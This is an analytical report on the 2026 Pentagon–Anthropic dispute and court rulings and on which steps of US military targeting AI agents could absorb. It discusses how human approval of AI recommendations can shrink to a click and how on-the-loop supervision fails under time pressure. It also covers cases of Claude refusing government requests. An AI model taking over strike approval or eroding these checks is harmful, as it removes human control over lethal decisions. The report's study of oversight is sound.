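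Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

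Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day. The war in Iran began a day later, while Maven still depended on Claude.

The Pentagon's best argument is that the government should decide, because voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will be available. Emil Michael declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That would be unworkable when a target, such as a launcher, is about to move. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms, but even an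 occasional call could take too long in combat.

Anthropic's best argument is about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave", including how they fail. A mistake by an autonomous weapon could kill people before anyone noticed. On surveillance, the company argued that existing laws were not written for what AI can now do with data on Americans. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

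In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in the two disputed uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD. That narrows the dispute, but Anthropic still had a reason to want the limits in writing. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after a review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, so "any lawful use" could later include a weapon that the Pentagon says it doesn't want today.

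The limits restricted targeting software less than the public argument suggested. They didn't stop Claude from summarizing reports on a launcher or drafting options for attacking it, as long as people made the decisions. Amodei also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in an operation that one of its executives had reportedly questioned. The limit on autonomous warfare mainly concerned handoff 9 (the approval) and what happens after it. A model could influence the eight earlier handoffs without breaching Anthropic's terms or coming under the Pentagon's senior review.

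### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts issued their final rulings a month apart.

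| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system | A supplier might manipulate the technology, even without a bad motive |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The exclusion was not unlawful retaliation |
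| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | The procedure didn't violate Anthropic's rights |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all claims | The Pentagon won, two judges to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no sign that the government really feared sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, the government had threatened to compel the company to supply Claude. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here". The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a model after deployment.

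The D.C. Circuit did not need to find that Anthropic intended sabotage to uphold its designation as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court relied on the company's theoretical ability to supply updates and on cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those cases.

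This concern has some basis, because training, unlike a contract term, can make a model refuse a task, and an officer may discover the refusal only in the middle of it. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version of Claude before approving it, and Anthropic can't change that version afterward. These tests should catch many refusals, though probably not all. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

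The D.C. majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the other law, so the two rulings are partly compatible. They differ more clearly on free speech. Neither ruling gives a supplier the right to impose terms on the Pentagon. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI company it likes, but objected to the additional penalties.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former security officials supported the request, pointing out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

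On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing because it saw no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The petition was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

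### Which model runs in Maven now?

The Pentagon probably no longer uses Claude. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that on October 5 the department told the BBC it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Hegseth's deadline had passed more than a month earlier, but several people familiar with the matter said the department was still using Claude the week before the statement, including in operations against Iran.

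The delay is good evidence that replacing a model inside Maven is slow. In March, a Reuters source said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software because Maven used many prompts and workflows made with Claude, according to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations. He may be right about the final switch, but it came after seven months of preparation, and his company had an obvious interest in it going smoothly.

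Press claims that OpenAI has replaced Anthropic in Maven are plausible but unconfirmed. The Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Two of the BBC's sources said that some military departments had recently adopted OpenAI's tools more widely, but that doesn't establish which model Maven uses. Maven may also use more than one model. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which relays the BBC's reporting, describes Maven sending data from satellite images and drone video to Claude "and other large language models", which helped identify possible military targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. If this account is accurate, the models did somewhat more than summarize documents, but it doesn't show that any of them chose a target.

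### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

The three companies' contracts for classified work don't seem to be fully public, so their terms are difficult to compare with Anthropic's. Hegseth's strategy requires the phrase "any lawful use" in every AI contract, and he told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. All three therefore probably accepted the phrase, but they could also have negotiated safeguards around it.

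OpenAI's deal apparently included a "safety layer". Such a layer could, for example, be a filter that blocks some requests, or only a log that records them. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the layer as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the same customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about whether it works.

Trump's June memorandum added conditions that may matter more than the phrase. According to Small Wars Journal, contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. The Pentagon must terminate contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum, although officials can grant waivers for up to a year. A supplier that discovered a dangerous fault in its model could still report it, but might need permission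 to switch the model off.

### Congress and international talks

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for information. Since late 2023, US law has required the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and a later law requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons. Neither law requires a review of software that only recommends targets.

In 2026, a U.S. Senate panel approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The rules don't seem to have become law. Their effect on targeting software would depend on whether they covered target recommendations as well as weapons. For instance, a ban on firing without human approval would not restrict software that only recommends targets.

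UN negotiations in Geneva concern lethal autonomous weapons, so they largely leave out software that advises a person. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broad enough to include decision-support software, but it isn't legally binding.

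## Which human handoffs could agents take over next?

Software already does most of the initial review of intelligence in US targeting, and directing cameras and drones is probably the next job agents could take over. People still validate targets, estimate civilian harm and approve strikes, mostly because of law, doctrine and caution. But if officers have only a minute or two for each target, they can carry out all of these steps with much less judgment.

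### Removed, merged, or reduced to a click

Sometimes a staff removes a handoff entirely, so nobody has to act at that point. Cameron Stanley, whose office became the Super Intelligence Office in November (Newsroom America), says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). People used to copy detections from one system to the next. Transportation Command's data feeds now also reach the Central Command commander's dashboard through shared links instead of slides and emails, according to The Vanguard USA. Few people will miss this dull work, but officers who copy coordinates by hand do occasionally notice errors, such as a location in the sea.

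Handoffs can also disappear when one person does several steps. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, one Maven user selects a target, compares the available aircraft and artillery, and orders the strike. If that user has mistaken irrigation pipe on a truck for launch tubes, no colleague checks the target before the order goes out.

A handoff can also be reduced to a click, with little judgment behind it. An officer must still approve each recommendation but lacks the time, information or freedom to refuse. This is the hardest change to detect from outside, because the organization chart and the log look the same as before. A log of 500 approvals in a row could mean that the recommendations were excellent or that nobody was checking them.

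### The eleven handoffs

In the table, "already absorbed" means software does most of the step in real operations. "Technically ready" means existing software can do the step, but a customer would still have to grant access and test the results. "Held" means people keep the step because of a rule or by choice, regardless of what the software can do. For some steps, the evidence concerns ordinary software because there seems to be no public evidence of an agent doing them.

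| Handoff | What the person adds | Furthest public evidence of software doing it | What still prevents a full transfer | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading intelligence | Doubts about sources, a sense of what is missing | Combat: Claude reportedly summarized documents during the Iran war | Unconnected databases, invented facts | Already absorbed, for the first reading |
| 2. Confirming a detection | A look at the actual picture | Combat: computer vision labels objects, and analysts confirm the labels | Errors, especially in bad weather | Held by choice |
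| 3. Tasking a sensor | Priorities among units that want the same drone | Demonstration: AIP turned a typed request into a drone flight | Permissions, competing requests | Technically ready |
| 4. Nominating the target | Responsibility for the claim that it is worth attacking | Announcement: Agent Network will offer options; reports of AI-suggested targets in combat are unconfirmed | Unknown rates of false alerts and misses | Technically ready, with unknown accuracy |
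| 5. Validating it | Judgment about law, orders and purpose | Exercise: a British program supports the legal review | Outdated records, law, doctrine | Held by rule; list checks are technically ready |
| 6. Drafting courses of action | The question to ask, and knowledge of what units can really do | Experiments: software drafted options in under a minute | Weak plans for cities and uneven fights | Technically ready, for first drafts |
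| 7. Choosing the strike asset | Factors that the ranking leaves out | Demonstration: Maven ranks assets, and US forces have used Maven in combat | Missing data on civilians and later needs | Ranking already absorbed; final choice held by choice |
| 8. Estimating civilian harm | A certified estimate and legal advice | Exercise: the same British program supports the estimate | Poor data on who is in a building, law | Held by rule |
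| 9. Approving the strike | Authority, and the power to refuse | None | Doctrine, Pentagon policy | Held by rule |
| 10. Sending the order | A last check that the order makes sense | Demonstration: Maven users order a strike on the targeting screen | The crew must still understand the order | Already absorbed, by ordinary software |
| 11. Assessing the result | An honest judgment of damage and civilian harm | Demonstration: Maven displays follow-up video, which people judge | Smoke, rubble, few reports from the ground | Held by choice |

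No staff could read everything that Maven processes, so the realistic alternative to having an agent read it is usually a keyword search. An agent that misses one important report in twenty may still find more than a tired analyst searching by keyword. People can add most by deciding which sources to trust, which they failed to do in time with the false report about the Chinese ship.

Staffs should be reluctant to stop confirming detections themselves, because the step takes so little time. An analyst who spends five seconds on each picture can look at 1,000 labeled pictures in less than an hour and a half. A customer could let labels pass automatically whenever the vision model's confidence is high, but the staff would save at most that hour and a half and would lose the easiest check in the chain.

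Target nomination will probably merge with the alert. An agent that flags a truck and attaches three ways to attack it has in effect nominated the truck. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon wants Agent Network to speed up tasks that now need manual coordination across systems and teams. Passing a nomination from the intelligence section to operations is one such task. The officer who used to nominate targets might then only remove bad ones from a list, which is easier to do carelessly than choosing the targets.

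Agents are ready to take over only the drafting of courses of action. A staff can use the drafts today if somebody who knows the unit checks them, but a person should still write the request. In Palantir's 2023 video, the operator asked only for ways to attack the tank, and the software offered only those.

Estimating civilian harm requires a calculation that software already supports and facts that it often lacks, such as whether a family has moved back into a house. Certified people and lawyers will probably keep doing this step for some time, and an agent could help them most by finding recent evidence about the people nearby.

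Once a commander has approved a strike, sending the order takes little judgment. But the crew that receives it watches the target until the end and can stop the attack if a school bus appears. If the commander picks an attack drone that flies itself, there may be no one in a position to see the bus, even though the handoff in the headquarters hasn't changed.

Staffs have a strong reason to keep people in charge of assessing strikes even if agents become good at it, because the assessment is how a force finds out whether the earlier steps went well. If an agent mistakes a truck carrying irrigation pipe for a launcher and then assesses the wreckage itself, it may report the burned pipe as a destroyed launcher. The staff would then miss the error and trust the agent slightly more.

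### Moving a sensor

Sensor tasking is the best candidate for agents to take over next. An agent that points a camera at the wrong field wastes ten minutes and usually detects the mistake at once. Interfaces for assigning these tasks already exist, as in Lattice, and customers can restrict an agent to surveillance tasks.

It is less clear that the job needs a language model, since a fixed rule can turn the nearest camera toward a ground sensor that detects vibrations. Scale AI argues that such systems are too rigid, because they can't use context that nobody wrote into their rules, and that agents add "judgement". This argument has some merit. If a patrol reported that a farmer starts his tractor at six each morning, a fixed rule would still send a drone after the tractor every day, while an agent that had read the report could leave the drone where it was. But the agent could also mistake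 a launcher's vibration for the tractor's and fail to send the drone.

The remaining obstacle is mostly deciding who gets a drone when more than one unit wants it. An agent can rank two requests by urgency, but somebody must decide whether protecting a convoy matters more than finding a launcher. A headquarters could reasonably start by giving agents control of fixed cameras, which few other units need, and then of drones that already belong to the unit. It could let an agent borrow a shared drone for ten minutes unless the other unit objects. Demonstrations and designs for this are public, but apparently no organizers have published how often an agent chose well in an exercise where it decided by itself where to send a military drone.

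A bad choice also affects what evidence an officer has when validating the target, so even this reversible step deserves a log.

### Validating a target

Validation involves two jobs. One is checking records, such as whether the coordinates are on a no-strike list or inside an area where the rules of engagement forbid artillery. A database query does this faster and more reliably than a person and should run every time. The other is judging whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and be lawful, and the records may not contain the answer.

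A lookup can't catch errors in the list itself, as the outdated record of the school in Minab showed. An agent would help more if it looked for reasons to reject a target, as with Palantir's newer tools, by comparing the record with recent images, local maps and remarks in other databases.

Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, and 5 of them have dangerously wrong records. An agent flags 4 of these and mistakenly flags 50 targets with sound records. If each review takes half an hour, people need 27 hours to review the 54 flagged targets, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. That helps a lot if the staff had no time for a full review anyway. But if they used to review all 1,000 and now review only the flagged ones, they save 473 hours and will almost certainly miss the fifth bad record, which they might have caught before. This danger is real, since some Central Command staff reportedly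 expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

Letting an agent object to a target but not clear one would therefore be sensible. Its false alarms would delay some strikes, and a delay can also kill people if a real launcher fires in the meantime. Letting an agent clear targets is much harder to defend on current evidence. Even the best model in the test by Li and colleagues broke legal constraints in 8 percent of cases, though the cases were deliberately difficult.

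### Choosing what to strike with

People have little reason to rank strike assets by hand. They still choose from the list, and the value of that choice depends on whether they know something the ranking leaves out. In the farm example, a planner may know that the only nearby jet has to protect a rescue helicopter in twenty minutes. An agent could find this in the day's orders and move the jet down the list, but it could miss an arrangement that two officers made by phone.

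Planners' choice among the software's options may become a routine approval sooner than any other human decision, because the software puts one option at the top. Armed forces could measure the change by recording the rate at which planners choose a different option. If planners take the top option in 98 percent of cases, testers should occasionally run exercises that put an unsuitable option first and see who notices. No armed force seems to have published this rate.

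For a single truck, choosing the asset is also nearly the same as choosing a course of action. An officer may soon receive the target, the weapon and the written order as one package to accept or reject as a whole, which would merge handoffs 6, 7 and 9. This would suit defense against a drone that arrives in three minutes, but it is much less suitable for a truck near a school, because an officer who objects to the size of the warhead needs an easy way to ask for a smaller one. If rejecting the package means starting again while the truck drives away, many officers will accept the larger warhead.

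### How many minutes does each target get?

According to CSIS, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched a far larger one in exercises. Twenty people on duty for all 24 hours would work 480 person-hours, or about 29 person-minutes for each of 1,000 targets.

Those minutes have to cover all eleven handoffs, an average of about 2.6 minutes each. If estimating civilian harm took 20 minutes, 8.8 minutes would remain for the other ten.

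The calculation doesn't describe what happened on February 28, because its figure of 20 people comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024. There seems to be no public figure for how many people worked on targets on February 28. With 200 people, the result is 4.8 hours per target, which is enough for a careful review of most cases. An argument that the staff had no time to think therefore depends almost entirely on a number the Pentagon hasn't published.

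Staffs had also prepared many of the targets long before the war. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 needed only a ten-minute recheck. The cell of 20 would spend 8,000 of its 28,800 minutes on these and have 104 minutes for each of the other 200. That schedule is comfortable only if ten minutes is enough to discover that a prepared record is years out of date, but in Minab, reviewers had apparently looked at the building several times over several years.

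The first day probably left the least time per target. According to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, US forces bombed more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, so the same 20 people would have had at most about 58 person-minutes per target. This average is a poor guide to the time available for targets that appear suddenly. If a launcher leaves within half an hour, ten people working on it at once can spend far more than 30 person-minutes in total, but none of them can spend more than half an hour.

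Agents could give the cell of 20 more time to judge each target, but better software can't guarantee it. If agents cut the reading and drafting for each target from 20 minutes to 5, the cell would have 15 more minutes for judgment. A commander could instead use the time saved to strike twice as many targets with the same people, or the same number with half the people, and the time for judging each target would fall back toward its original level.

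### Approving a strike

Technically, approval would be the easiest handoff to automate, because a customer would only have to let the software send an order it currently places in an officer's queue. No public evidence shows that an agent has approved a strike. The Department of War promises that Agent Network "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision", but the Pentagon can change this policy, as it can Directive 3000.09.

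Human approval is more likely to shrink than to disappear. One officer approving 1,000 strikes in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds per strike. Ten officers on duty throughout would have about 14 minutes per strike. Commanders can also approve prepared targets together as part of a plan. This is efficient and can be done carefully, but "every decision" may then refer to one signature on a list of several hundred places.

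Approval can also come earlier. Brian Hermann, who buys cyber software for the Defense Information Systems Agency, described this for computer network defense in MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine*. People would first review and approve each response rule an AI system writes. Later, as they became comfortable, they would let some rules take effect immediately. Hermann added that the Pentagon isn't ready for this at scale, partly because an enemy might poison the AI.

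In targeting, a commander could similarly approve a category of target, such as any launcher in the valley that has just fired and is far from houses. Commanders already make some decisions about urgent targets in advance, but a crew then applies them. If an agent applied them instead, the commander's judgment would cover only the cases the commander thought of when setting the rule, which probably wouldn't include a launcher with captured civilians on board.

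### Army Cyber Command's gradual transfer

Army Cyber Command is the best-documented case of an American military organization deciding step by step what agents may do alone. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people whose only job is to build agents, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026). Each agent trains for a job that a person also does, such as analyzing a suspicious computer. According to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*, an agent must pass the command's job qualification before it receives a supervised mission.

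The agents first worked in an isolated test environment, and Army Cyber Command then let them into the Army's part of the Pentagon network "over time", according to The Vanguard USA. People retrain the agents after mistakes. A governance board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026), though people were still checking everything in October. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the commander, told his staff that they needed a "risk acceptance continuum", Breaking Defense reports, which would presumably define how much risk agents may take in different circumstances.

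The pressure to loosen the limits is easy to understand. Eubank claimed that an agent had finished in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, but he didn't describe the task or the quality of the work. The Army is also buying agents that respond to intrusions within limits set by a human operator, on the premise that thousands of automated attacks could arrive at once, according to MeriTalk (2026). Eubank thought the open question was whether people were ready to let the agents act. The command isn't this cautious about everything it builds, since it also wants an offensive cyber tool that would run with minimal human oversight, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

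Sensor tasking would suit a gradual, supervised handoff. An agent could first suggest where to point a camera, then point it while an analyst watched, and finally work alone on quiet nights. Staff would soon learn how often the agent was wrong, and pointing a camera the wrong way would rarely hurt anyone.

It suits strikes much less well. As a statistical rule of thumb, an agent that makes no mistakes in N independent cases probably has a true error rate below 3/N (with 95 percent confidence). To show that it wrongly clears fewer than one target in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 flawless cases. A staff working at the pace of the first day in Iran could collect that many cases in three days, but testers would also have to know the right answer in each one. The official record of the school in Minab was wrong for years, so a test based on that record would have marked an agent correct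 for repeating the error.

Even a proven error rate of one in 1,000 would have meant about 13 wrongly cleared targets among the 13,000 that US forces reportedly struck in the first month. Nobody has published the human error rate either, so it is unknown whether people did better or worse.

Treating agents like recruits has other limits. In Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, RAND researcher William Marcellino says that armies trust a 19-year-old corporal with a loaded weapon because he understands enough about the world to know what he shouldn't do, and that current public AI lacks this understanding. Models have improved quickly, so that may already overstate the gap in many ordinary situations. Two other differences from human soldiers will last longer. Copies of one agent share the same blind spots, and an agent that has qualified for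 a task may be switched a month later to a new model that hasn't earned the same freedom.

### In the loop or on the loop?

Scale AI makes the fullest case for having commanders supervise agents instead of approving each action. Its main argument is that hypersonic missiles and massed drones leave no time for a chain of approvals, and it quotes Army Secretary Dan Driscoll as saying that against 1,000 drones "a mere human brain can no longer keep up". Patriot and Aegis can already fire without waiting for approval, and units whose communications are jammed may have no commander to ask. In a longer version of the argument, agents would interpret events first and propose options, while people would "set intent, apply judgment, and own the risk".

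Craig Martell, a former head of the Pentagon's AI office with no product to sell in this debate, reached a similar conclusion. He told The Washington Times in 2024 that keeping a human in the loop for every autonomous decision was no longer possible. He is clearly right if that includes decisions as minor as turning a camera.

The case for letting agents approve strikes is much weaker, partly because Scale uses "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. Tadross and Jonker describe the commander in the loop as "manually reviewing every data packet", which no commander does. Scale's longer paper describes a commander on the loop as receiving higher-level courses of action "for decision", but a commander who must decide before anything happens is in the loop by the usual definition. Much of the argument is therefore about giving the reading and sorting to agents, and a commander could accept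 that and still approve each strike.

Scale would give agents less autonomy than its slogan suggests. It would set the degree of autonomy by type of mission, with the most freedom for actions that are urgent, tightly limited or largely reversible. It expects that individual targeting, fighting in cities and attacks that could escalate a war will need a direct human decision, "even at some cost in tempo". By that standard, a human would still make the decision about the truck beside the village. Scale also acknowledges that standard measures of AI reliability are still immature, which is a problem for an argument that people should supervise agents instead of checking their work.

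Supervision also has a practical weakness, because a supervisor can stop only what he notices in time. If agents start a strike every 86 seconds and allow a minute for objections, he has to understand each case within that minute. This is harder than approving each strike, because silence counts as consent. If jamming cuts the link, he can't object at all, and the human on the loop is then out of the loop. Small Wars Journal makes the opposite criticism, that Scale still assumes a war people can barely manage, and that more capable AI may make even this kind of supervision unrealistic. That may be true of drone swarms, but it is a poor reason to give up control over slower decisions now.

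The Pentagon's promise that commanders keep every decision avoids these problems, leaves one identifiable person with the power to refuse, and gives courts and investigators a starting point. But it covers only decisions that reach a commander, and launchers below an agent's alert threshold never reach one. It also sets no minimum time or information for making a decision.

A commander may also be free to reject the AI's advice only in theory. The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, an opinion column, asks what happens to a commander who ignores that advice and then loses a battle. If the military punishes that commander, others will learn to follow the software whatever they think of it. The column also warns that staffs who plan by pressing a button may lose the skill of critical analysis and become unable to judge the advice. Both effects are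 speculative, but a rule about who approves strikes would have no influence on them, because they would develop slowly in promotion boards and training courses.

The Pentagon could make its promise more meaningful by limiting how many strikes one officer may approve in an hour, except in self-defense, and by protecting officers who refuse a recommendation and record why. It could also publish how often officers refuse. A limit of four an hour would give an officer 15 minutes for each target, and approving 1,000 strikes in a day would require at least 11 officers on duty around the clock.
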